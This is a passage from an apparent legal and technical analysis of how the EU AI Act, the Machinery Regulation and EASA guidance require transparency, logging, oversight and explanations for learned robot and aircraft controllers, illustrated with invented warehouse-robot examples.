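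The article fits the grasping policy less well. A bank employee can consider a credit score before using it, but a grasping policy outputs a movement that is over before anyone could interpret it. The provider can still state which boxes the policy can handle and how often it drops them.

Commentators disagree on whether this kind of information is enough. The best support for a stricter reading is a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, the design should enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works". Article 13 also sets requirements for the system's design, so a good manual may not make up for a design that makes the system hard for deployers to understand. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques as a way to comply, because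 they make the system's operation more transparent and directly provide information that helps explain its outputs.

The German engineering association VDE emphasizes documents and treats the instructions for use as the core of transparency. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, does not settle what transparency requires. CERRE sees the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty because the same provisions have to work for very different techniques and uses.

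The wording of Article 13 fits the documentary reading better. If every high-risk system had to explain its outputs, lawmakers would have had little reason to put "where applicable" before the passage on explanatory capabilities. The article also requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. A recital can guide interpretation but does not create a duty by itself. However, the article does not specify when the passage applies. It might cover only systems that already have an explanation function, or every use in which a deployer needs one. In the second case, software that rejects job applicants might need such a function even if the warehouse robot did not.

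Busuioc (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, traces the opacity of AI to technical complexity and the secrecy of the companies that own the systems. Instructions for use can greatly reduce the opacity caused by secrecy, but they help much less with complexity, because a provider cannot document what its own engineers do not know.

### Documents, oversight and logs

Authorities and notified bodies receive more than deployers do. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency*, discusses such disclosure to oversight bodies under the name "qualified transparency". Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents. They include:

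- the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms;
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- the objective that the engineers chose for the system, and "the relevance of the different parameters";
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

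This is a description of the system's design, and a provider can write most of it even if the network is opaque. If the grasping policy worked like π0.5, a few sentences on how it turns noise into movements would cover its general logic and training objective.

The phrase about parameters is harder to satisfy if it means the network's weights, because the provider of a model like π0.5 would have to state the relevance of about 3.3 billion numbers. It more plausibly means settings that engineers choose, such as the number of steps the model takes to turn noise into a movement, which the provider can list on a page. This reading is more plausible because the phrase appears among the design specifications, and Annex IV applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

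The provider must also document any pre-trained system it took from another company and how it modified that system. A robot maker can describe its own modifications but depends on the supplier for information about the original system. Article 25, as amended, therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's design must enable the people who supervise it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and avoid relying on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, override it and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Of these tasks, only interpreting the output might require some insight into the network, for which the article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods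 available". A provider that has no reliable tool for interpreting its grasping policy is therefore not obviously in breach.

Speed is a bigger problem for oversight of a robot. If the arm moves at 1 m/s and the supervisor takes one second to press the stop button, the arm travels a metre before it begins to brake. A supervisor can take a robot out of service after it drops three boxes but will seldom prevent a sudden blow. For a humanoid, reaching a safe state may be the harder requirement, since the robot can fall when its motors stop.

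The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to log events, but not the reasons for them. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk, and help monitor it in use. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The warehouse robot could log the time of every stop and every sensor failure without anyone understanding its networks.

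But the detector cannot log a person it misses. To find such cases, a provider needs a second source of data, such as a laser scanner whose readings engineers can compare with the detector's output. A strict authority might argue that Article 12 requires this second source, since a log that omits missed people does little to identify risky situations.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the Act's most direct requirement to explain a decision. It applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the person considers the effect harmful, she can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

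Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which names sensitive uses of AI such as certain tasks in hiring, education and law enforcement. A worker hit by the warehouse robot therefore has no right to an explanation merely because the robot is a high-risk product. The article also applies only to decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, and a swing of the arm is hardly such a decision. It excludes one part of Annex III, critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used in managing road traffic, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

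A robot's data can still lead to a decision that the article covers. If the warehouse feeds the robot's camera images into a system that rates its workers, that system probably falls under Annex III as a tool for managing workers. A worker dismissed because of a low rating could then demand an explanation of the dismissal, though not of how the robot moves.

It is uncertain how much the deployer of an opaque model would have to tell her. The phrase "the role of the AI system" suggests an account of the procedure, which a deployer can give without understanding the network. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants the explanation to also include the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. For a neural network, explaining how it reached the outcome could require a true causal account.

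The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect until then.

### Sections A and B

These duties can apply to a robot's AI through Article 6(1), which classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. The section of Annex I that lists the law determines how the requirements apply to the provider.

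| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Toys, lifts, medical devices and others | Cars, aircraft and, since 27 July 2026, machinery |
| Possible robots | A surgical robot, a robot toy | The warehouse robot, a driverless van |
| How the requirements apply | Directly, as part of the product's conformity assessment | Through the law for that kind of product |
| When | From 2 August 2028 | For machinery, by 2 August 2028; for the others, no common deadline |

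Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to Section B products. The exceptions are the classification rule, the articles that amend other laws, and a provision that lets member states permit real-world tests, so Articles 11 to 14 do not apply directly. For aircraft, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The European Parliament and Council write in a recital that they expect the laws in Section B to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

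The Commission has a firmer obligation for machinery law, to which it must add health and safety requirements that "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and provide a consistent level of protection. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

A warehouse robot with Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, which is still in Section A, so the direct duties could have applied to it again. The amendment prevents this in many cases, because a third-party assessment no longer counts if a product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

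Even in Section A, the Commission can limit duties of the AI Act where a product law already gives equal or better corresponding protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start can also keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For a learned controller, the provider and the authority would have to settle whether retraining the network is a significant change in design, because the robot might behave quite differently even though its hardware is identical.

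### The amended definition of "safety component"

Under the original Act, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment keeps both tests but adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of automation, convenience, performance, quality control and similar purposes. The next paragraph removes that exclusion if the AI's failure "would endanger health and safety".

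The new definition is therefore narrower, but perhaps not by much. The European Commission had already interpreted the old definition in nearly the same way in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. In one example, AI adjusts the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

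The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will have to reflect the amendment, because the draft quotes the old definition.

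### Classifying the two networks

| Question | Person detector | Grasping policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does an Annex I law cover the product? | Yes, the robot is machinery | Yes, for the same reason |
| Is the network's purpose to prevent or reduce risks? | Yes, it stops the robot to protect people | No, it moves boxes |
| Would its failure endanger people? | Yes, though its purpose already makes it a safety component | Depends on the rest of the robot |
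| Does machinery law require a third-party assessment? | Depends on that law's list | Depends on the same list |
| Which section applies? | B | B |

The detector is the easier case. The European Commission gives the example of a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. For the third-party assessment, the draft guidelines refer to a list of machinery in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, and the detector is high-risk if that list covers it. It stays high-risk even if the law lets the maker avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, because the choice of procedure does not change the classification.

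The grasping policy does not meet the test of purpose, so its classification depends on what happens when it fails. In one example, the arm carries a 12-kilogram box at a height of two metres and a speed of 1 m/s. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the robot begins to stop when the person is 1.48 metres away, the minimum distance calculated earlier for this speed. At that moment, the policy opens the gripper by mistake.

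- The box takes √(2 × 2 / 9.81) = 0.64 seconds to fall to the floor.
- It keeps moving forward at 1 m/s and covers 0.64 metres in that time.
- The person covers 1.6 × 0.64 = 1.02 metres.

Together, they would cover 1.66 metres, which is more than the distance between them, so the box can hit the person before it lands. Although the detector and brakes work and the arm stops in time, the policy's failure has endangered the person, which makes the policy a safety component.

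If the same arm carries the box only half a metre above the floor, the box lands after 0.32 seconds. The box and the person cover 0.83 metres between them, which leaves a gap of 0.65 metres. If the box doesn't slide far, the failure damages the box but injures no one. Changing the height of a shelf can therefore change the classification, even if the network stays the same. A maker could keep its policy out of the high-risk class by changing the equipment around it, for example by adding a gripper that stays closed when it loses its signal, or a cage that catches falling boxes.

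The definition also covers danger to property, so it might include a policy that could damage a box. The European Commission counts damage to property as harm but excludes "purely financial loss" and minor losses of service. A policy that crushes a crate of glasses damages property in the ordinary sense, but the new paragraph that brings automation back into the definition mentions only health and safety. An authority could reasonably decide either way, though it would be odd to treat every gripper that might break something as high-risk.

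A policy that can injure someone must also meet the condition on third-party assessment to be classified as high-risk. If the machinery list covers the detector but not the robot as a whole, the policy may fall outside the high-risk class even though its failure can hurt people. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise makers of machines and robots to classify borderline functions early because the result affects market access and liability.

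### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into requirements engineers can check. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them in May 2023. The two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline, and the work was still unfinished in April 2026, according to the Commission. Until the standards appear, a provider has no agreed test for Article 13 and has to argue that its instructions and displays are good enough.

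The delay was the main reason for postponing the duties. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports a postponement of sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve months for products, and says the Commission published its long-awaited guidance in the same week.

Robot makers may be able to use the same standards, because until the EU has standards for AI in machinery, a robot that meets the relevant AI Act standards will count as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements. Whether the AI Act standards require an explanation function or accept a manual instead could therefore also affect how robots are designed.

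### For and against moving machinery

The European Parliament and Council justify the move by citing the risk of overlapping requirements. A robot maker already has to assess hazards, write instructions and prepare a technical file under machinery law, and would have had to do similar work under the AI Act. One set of requirements is cheaper to follow. Machinery specialists are also more likely to notice that "interpreting the output" means little for a moving arm, and could write a more suitable requirement. The common date of 2 August 2028 is meant to prevent a gap in protection.

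In another recital of the same regulation, lawmakers maintain that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, including unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complements product laws "without duplicating them". If so, the argument about overlap is weaker, and the move saves less work than its supporters suggest. Makers will also still have to determine whether their AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because the new machinery requirements will apply to AI in that class. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act's definition of a safety component is independent of the one in machinery law, so makers still have to work with both.

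Some duties may also be lost. The Commission must carry over the requirements on the system itself, including Articles 11 to 14, and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incident reporting. It does not have to carry over the duties of deployers, such as assigning a suitably equipped person to oversee the system. Machinery law could therefore require that people be able to supervise a robot without requiring the warehouse to assign anyone to do so, although workplace safety rules may fill part of that gap. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 25 either, so a robot maker might have to rely on its bargaining power to get information about a network it has bought.

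The move also affects who checks the robot. For Section A products, the amendment introduces codes that show which kinds of AI a notified body is qualified to assess, with separate codes for systems that process images and systems that learn from their environment. The type-approval rules for driverless vehicles are weaker here because they do not specify any qualification in machine learning. Machinery has no code because it has left Section A, so machinery law will determine whether the assessor of a learned person detector must understand machine learning.

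The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, but the regulation sets no earlier deadline for the Commission to adopt them. A maker designing a robot for 2028 may therefore have to choose its networks before it knows what it will have to explain about them.

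## The EU Machinery Regulation: robots that must say what they will do and why

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive under which companies now sell robots in the EU. It requires some machines to communicate to their operators what they are about to do and why, which none of the regimes above requires. The duty is weaker than it first appears, and it may not apply to most of today's learned controllers.

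The regulation covers factory and warehouse robots. It excludes aircraft, vehicles that need type approval, and most household appliances, so it might not cover the kitchen arm in somebody's home. Manufacturers must meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, several of which apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether it includes a network that engineers train once and then freeze. The examples below assume at first that it does.

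### What the duty to communicate requires

The duty is part of a section on ergonomics, which requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking account of a list of principles. One principle is to adapt the machine, "where relevant", so that it responds appropriately to people and communicates its planned actions comprehensibly to operators. The phrase "what it is going to do and why" is a bracketed example of what to communicate.

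A manufacturer could therefore argue that reasons are only an example of what a robot might communicate. But lawmakers chose that example, so a manufacturer that leaves out the "why" should at least be able to show that its operators don't need it. Under Annex III, if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design must come as close as possible. A manufacturer that cannot extract the true reasons from its network is therefore not automatically in breach.

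Operators include people who install, clean or repair a machine, but not a worker who walks past. The robot must respond appropriately to that worker, but it does not have to communicate its plans to them. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) suggests that people who oversee a robot may need more detail than others nearby, and that a hospital robot might need further ways of communicating with patients and their families. It also notes a paradox in the term "operator", since an operator traditionally controls a machine but an autonomous machine acts without direct control.

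A separate rule covers mobile robots that work without an operator's constant involvement. If such a robot needs a remote supervisor, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, with alerts about dangerous situations. The robot must not be able to run when this supervisory function is off. The rule applies to both programmed and learned controllers, and it does not require the robot to give reasons for its actions.

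### A light, a path and a sentence

Suppose a vision-language-action model like π0.5 controls the warehouse robot's arm, and a worker tells it to put heavy boxes on the bottom shelf. The manufacturer could communicate the robot's plans in three ways. The figures here are invented.

An amber light could come on before the arm moves. If the signal that releases the motors also switches on the light, the light will rarely be wrong. A worker can see at a glance that the arm is about to move, but not where it will go.

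A projector could draw the arm's next movements on the floor. The network already produces a short sequence of movements, so the drawing can match the commands the motors are about to receive. But if the sequence covers one second and the arm moves at 1 m/s, the path is only a metre long. The worker gets one second's notice, and the next sequence may go in another direction.

A screen could display a generated sentence such as "I am putting this box on the bottom shelf because it is heavy." Of the three options, only this one gives a reason. At four words a second, the worker would need about three seconds to read it, and the arm could travel three metres in that time. The robot would have to wait or display the sentence early. If it moved a box every ten seconds, it would produce 360 sentences an hour. Annex III requires manufacturers to avoid overloading operators with information and to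 avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, so giving a reason for every movement could conflict with these requirements.

The sentence may also be false. The robot's cameras cannot weigh a box, and perhaps most of the heavy boxes in the training data were brown. Engineers could test this with 100 boxes of each kind:

| Box | Placed on the bottom shelf |
|---|---|
| Brown and heavy | 98 |
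| Brown and light | 94 |
| White and heavy | 9 |
| White and light | 5 |

Changing the colour changes the result for 89% of boxes, while changing the weight does so for only 4%. In TS 6254's terms, "because it is heavy" is a justification but not the rationale. A worker who believes that explanation might stand under the top shelf while the robot lifts a heavy white box onto that shelf.

The clause does not explicitly require the reason to be true. Its aim is to reduce stress, but that is a weak argument for accepting a reassuring but false reason. A robot that gives a false reason has not communicated why it acts, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover predictable human behaviour, which includes trusting what the screen displays.

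The sentence's value as evidence also depends on how the robot produces it. If a second model watches the video and writes a comment, the comment has no effect on the movement. Other controllers write a short plan first and then use it to produce the movement. Engineers can change "bottom" to "top" in the plan and see whether the arm goes up. If it does, the text is good evidence of what the robot will do, though it doesn't show why the model chose that shelf. The text can also stay the same while the movement changes, as it often did in the NVIDIA pilot.

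Some reasons are much easier to get right. "Stopped because the detector reports a person in aisle 4" is true if the detector's output triggered the stop, even if nobody knows what in the image caused the detection. A manufacturer could display the instruction the robot received, the shelf it is heading for and the cause of each stop, and leave out reasons the model makes up. Operators could rely on this information, although it wouldn't fully explain why the robot acted as it did.

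### Staying within the assessed limits

The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a separate controller can block any command that would move the arm outside it. The task is harder to enforce, because a vision-language-action model accepts almost any instruction. Mahler also points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and change their minds, but he leaves the problem to future standards. The manufacturer could define the task as moving closed boxes of up to 15 kg and have the system reject other instructions. But the network might still misinterpret an accepted instruction and make the arm pick up a worker's toolbox within the permitted movement space.

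The risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. For example, if the robot learns to move at 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the separation distance calculated earlier rises from 1.48 to about 2.1 metres. The manufacturer must have either assessed the higher speed or prevented the robot from learning it. The regulation permits learning after sale if the changes cannot lead to hazardous situations. TR 5469 is stricter and permits it only where the AI cannot affect safety. According to IBF Solutions, the draft of the new EN ISO 12100 includes material from ISO's technical report on machine learning within limits, which could help manufacturers assess these hazards.

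The regulation also requires that such a machine can be corrected "at all times" to keep it safe. Engineers can't fix a neural network by rewriting a faulty line of code, and retraining takes time, so they would probably have to restore an earlier version or tighten the limits around the network.

For every control system, learned or not, manufacturers must also pay particular attention to preventing a held object from falling. The policy in the previous section that opened its gripper by mistake would be a problem under this rule even if the AI Act did not treat it as a safety component.

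### Records and the technical file

A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. For the warehouse robot, this requirement covers the person detector, but not why the grasping policy chose a shelf.

How much to record depends on what counts as the process. Suppose the detector checks ten images a second and gives each a score, and the robot stops when the score reaches 0.5. At 12 bytes each, a year of time-stamped scores takes up about 4 gigabytes. An authority could see from them that the detector gave a score of 0.31 just before an accident, but not what the camera showed. Keeping every image from one 1,280 × 960 pixel camera would take about 1,200 terabytes before compression. The manufacturer could keep only images with scores near 0.5, but would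 lose the worst cases, in which the detector gave a visible person a score close to zero.

All machines must also keep a log of each safety software version installed after sale, and each entry must be kept for five years after the upload. The log identifies the version but does not contain the network's weights, which engineers would need to rerun a decision.

Mahler compares the decision data with the AI Act's event logs, which companies must keep for at least six months. He expects the differences to cause practical difficulties. The decision data serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the Machinery Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. Mahler notes that other laws might still require disclosure.

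The technical file, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years, must include the explanations needed to understand how the machine operates. Where sensor data control safety-related operations, the file must also give, "where appropriate", a design account that describes the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed and tested it.

An authority can also request the "source code or programming logic" of safety-related software if it needs them to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The program that runs the detector fits this definition, but the detector's weights do not. The regulation does not define "programming logic", which could cover the weights or only a description of the network and its training. The weights would be more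 useful to an authority because it could run its own tests on them, even though it could not read them.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

Several of these duties depend on the answer, and others apply either way:

| Requirement | Only for self-evolving machines? |
|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions to operators | Yes |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Yes |
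| Record safety-related decisions | Yes |
| Have a notified body assess a learned safety system built into the machine | Yes |
| Log versions of safety software | No |
| Describe the data and testing in the technical file | No |
| Give a mobile robot's supervisor a complete view | No |

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours a narrow reading. A frozen detector gives the same score to the same image after a year in use, so it has not evolved. A recital exempts software from mandatory outside assessment if it is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Mahler also treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning, giving the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles as it moves around.

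The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading based on capability, under which a network trained before sale still counts if its makers designed it to adapt its behaviour based on that training. Testing companies could gain from this reading, because it sends more products to outside assessors. IBF Solutions goes further and presents the risk-assessment passage on evolving behaviour as the regulation's definition of AI, although the passage does not define the term.

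The law's purpose provides better arguments for the broad reading. In another recital, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems. A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty. Intertek itself observes that only a small share of AI applications keep learning in use, and manufacturers have good reasons to avoid such learning in a safety function.

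On the wording alone, the narrow reading is stronger, but it doesn't settle every case. A robot with frozen weights might store workers' corrections, such as "don't use shelf 12", in a memory that it consults before each task. Its behaviour would change from week to week while the network stayed the same, so "partially self-evolving" seems a fair description.

#### Who assesses the detector

Annex I lists the products that need special assessment procedures. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and similar systems built into machines. A notified body must take part in assessing them. The manufacturer may assess Part B products on its own if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. It always assesses unlisted products on its own.

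| How the manufacturer sells the detector | If "self-evolving" includes frozen networks | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, as a safety component | Notified body | Part B, which lists devices that detect people; notified body unless suitable standards exist |
| Built into the robot | Notified body, for the detector only | Probably the manufacturer alone |

The same network could therefore need a third-party assessment when a company sells it separately but not when the company builds it into a robot. To avoid this difference for self-evolving systems, the European Union states in a recital that a third party should assess them in both cases.

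The grasping policy is outside Part A on either reading because it does not ensure a safety function. Part A therefore does not require a notified body to examine it, even though it may be the largest and most opaque network in the robot. This makes the duty to communicate planned actions more important, because that duty concerns what the whole machine is about to do.

The Commission can amend Annex I, based partly on accident data from member states. The Machinery Expert Group (2025), which advises the Commission on machinery law, recorded that these data were due in July 2025 and every five years after that, and that the Commission then has another year to analyse them and propose changes. Data collected before learned detectors are common will be of little help in judging whether frozen networks need outside assessment.

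### The AI requirements due by August 2028

The July 2026 amendment requires machinery law to reflect the AI Act's requirements by 2 August 2028, but it does not define "self-evolving". The dispute over that term therefore also affects which systems must meet the new requirements, because AI in machinery is high-risk only if machinery law requires a third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a detector that is built into a robot and no longer learns would probably be exempt from both the assessment and the new AI requirements.

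The Commission will add the requirements through a delegated act, which lets it change parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. It must consult national experts first. The European Parliament and Council then each have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. To meet the deadline, the Commission would normally have to adopt the act by early June 2028, or by early April if it wants to allow for an extension. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers have to work with the existing text of Annex III.

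The Commission will also have to fit the AI Act's requirements to duties already in machinery law. It could keep the one-year record of safety decisions and add the AI Act's log of events, or combine the two. It could also connect the AI Act's requirement that people be able to interpret a system's output with the duty to communicate what a robot will do and why. But that duty can also apply to robots without high-risk AI, which the new requirements will not cover.

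Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but only "as regards high-risk AI systems", which seems to mean only for the new requirements. A manufacturer that follows an AI Act standard on transparency may therefore still have to justify its robot's lights, displays and sentences separately.

Official guidance on the existing requirements is still in draft and may change. According to IBF Solutions, the Machinery Expert Group approved draft chapters of a guide to Annex III on 5 November 2026, and the Commission released them as a "Temporary and Partial Publication". The guide will not bind the courts, but authorities and notified bodies will probably follow it when they decide whether a warning light is enough to meet a robot's communication requirement.

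## Aviation: explainability written out as objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, has written 19 numbered objectives for explainability, EXP-01 to EXP-19. Machinery law, by contrast, does not specify whether a warning light is a sufficient explanation. EASA separates the objectives for engineers and investigators from those for pilots. None of the objectives is binding yet, and a manufacturer could meet many of them with a network that nobody can interpret.

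### From concept papers to a rule proposal

EASA's first concept paper, from December 2021, covered AI that assists people. The objectives discussed here come from Issue 2, from March 2024, which added AI that shares tasks with people. EASA presents Issue 2 as an early view of what it may expect rather than as definitive guidance, but the agency can apply the material to a particular aircraft project.

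EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal is meant to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) gave 2026 as the planned year for this proposal, but it had not been published as of September.

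In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and aircraft that operate without on-the-spot supervision. Issue 2 had deferred reinforcement learning, although engineers often use it to train robot controllers.

EASA wrote the NPA in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft only through aviation law. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council also changes the EU's basic aviation regulation, and rule-makers must take the high-risk requirements into account when they regulate AI safety components.

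### Explanations for the crew and for everyone else

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has, and the explanation that the person using it needs depends on the level:

| Level | EASA's example | Explanation during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augments a person's abilities | An improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
| 1B: helps a person decide | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the decision |
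| 2A: cooperates on assigned tasks | Automatic configuration for landing | Enough to work with the system |
| 2B: collaborates on a shared goal | A virtual co-pilot beside a single human pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A: acts alone, but a person can override it | One person on the ground manages several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B: acts without supervision | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

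At level 3B, the only remaining audience for explanations is engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, whom EASA covers under "development & post-ops" explainability. EASA expects them to need explanations at every level from 1 to 3, in a depth that depends mainly on how dangerous a failure would be.

Four objectives show the difference between the two audiences:

- EXP-03, for engineers, authorities and investigators at all these levels: the maker should "identify and document the methods" that meet their needs for explanation.
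- EXP-09, also at all these levels: the maker should provide the means to record the data "necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour" of the system.
- EXP-12, for users from level 1B: the user should be able to judge from the explanation whether a decision or action is appropriate.
- EXP-17, for users from level 1B: the maker should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation".

Suppose a level 1B assistant advises a crew to fly 40 minutes to airport B, although airport A is 25 minutes away. Its explanation might give the crosswind at A, the source of the weather report and the trade-off between wind and fuel. EASA wants explanations to be shorter when time is critical, so if there is smoke in the cabin, the crew might see only "Crosswind at A above limit".

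EXP-17 appears stricter than the guidance that lets service robots give plausible reasons. If the assistant chose B mainly because crews in its training data usually went there, citing the crosswind would justify the choice without giving the rationale for it, and the maker could hardly call the explanation valid. Engineers can test this by lowering the crosswind in the input and checking whether the advice changes.

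The objectives for engineers and investigators require less insight into the network than their title suggests. Only one of the nine, EXP-03, calls for a method of explaining the model or its outputs. EXP-01 and EXP-02 cover who needs an explanation and why. EXP-04 to EXP-09 concern confidence scores, monitoring and recording. EXP-05, for example, calls for a monitor that checks whether inputs remain within the operational design domain. These safeguards are useful, but engineers can build them around an opaque network. The methods that EASA mentions for image networks include saliency maps, which the NVIDIA study of driving standards found poorly suited to causal analysis. EASA calls its list illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques.

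### Learning assurance

Makers of conventional aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires two-way traceability between requirements and code, much as IEC 61508 does. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this traceability breaks down for neural networks. Its stronger reason is that no detailed design connects the requirements to the weights. Its other reason is that the standard assumes the same input always produces the same output, but this is weak because a frozen network can usually satisfy that assumption.

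Under EASA's proposed "learning assurance", the maker has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model performs well enough, including on new data and in difficult conditions. The process is W-shaped, with two joined Vs. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will run the model.

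One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing guidance system, which it studied with the company Daedalean. The main steps for a network that finds the runway in camera images might look like this (the figures are invented).

**Data requirements.** Engineers define the operational design domain, such as daylight approaches from 3 kilometres out, and set quality requirements for the images and labels. They keep separate data for training, tuning and final testing. Under objective DM-08, they then check that the data suit the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, or hypercubes, and measuring how much data each contains. Eight parameters, such as distance, height and the angle of the sun, with ten intervals each, produce 100 million boxes. Some boxes describe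 impossible approaches, and the maker has to distinguish these from possible approaches that its pilots never flew.

**Evidence of generalisation.** Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the network may do on new data. LM-14 asks the maker to check those limits on the test data. If the n test images are independent and come from the same conditions as real use, a standard result is

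true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 100,000 images and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.39 percentage points. A network that fails on 0.1 per cent of test images therefore fails on at most 0.49 per cent of new ones, at 95 per cent confidence.

Deriving a useful bound from the training data is much harder, because the network was chosen to fit that data. A simple bound has to allow for every network that training could have produced. If the network has k bits of parameters, the added term becomes √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). For a million 32-bit parameters and 100,000 training images, this term exceeds 1,000 percentage points, so the bound is useless to the authority. Tighter bounds exist, but the maker has to show that their assumptions hold.

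Objective LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm, so training on slightly different images should not produce a very different network. LM-12 covers the stability of the trained model, which the maker should verify across the whole operational design domain. The model fails if a slightly brighter image moves the detected runway by 50 metres. The maker must also check that converting the network for the aircraft's computer, for example by rounding its weights, has not changed these properties.

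None of these steps shows why the network recognises a runway. EASA accepts that engineers "may not always be able to open" the black box, and provides for additional measures to reduce the remaining risk. It also limits where makers can use learned components, based on aviation's development assurance levels, which run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects are minor. For now, EASA intends to accept networks trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D, and those trained on unlabelled data only at D. Makers also should not assign a learned component a lower level than the function would otherwise need, although an independent backup can sometimes justify such a reduction for conventional components.

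### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

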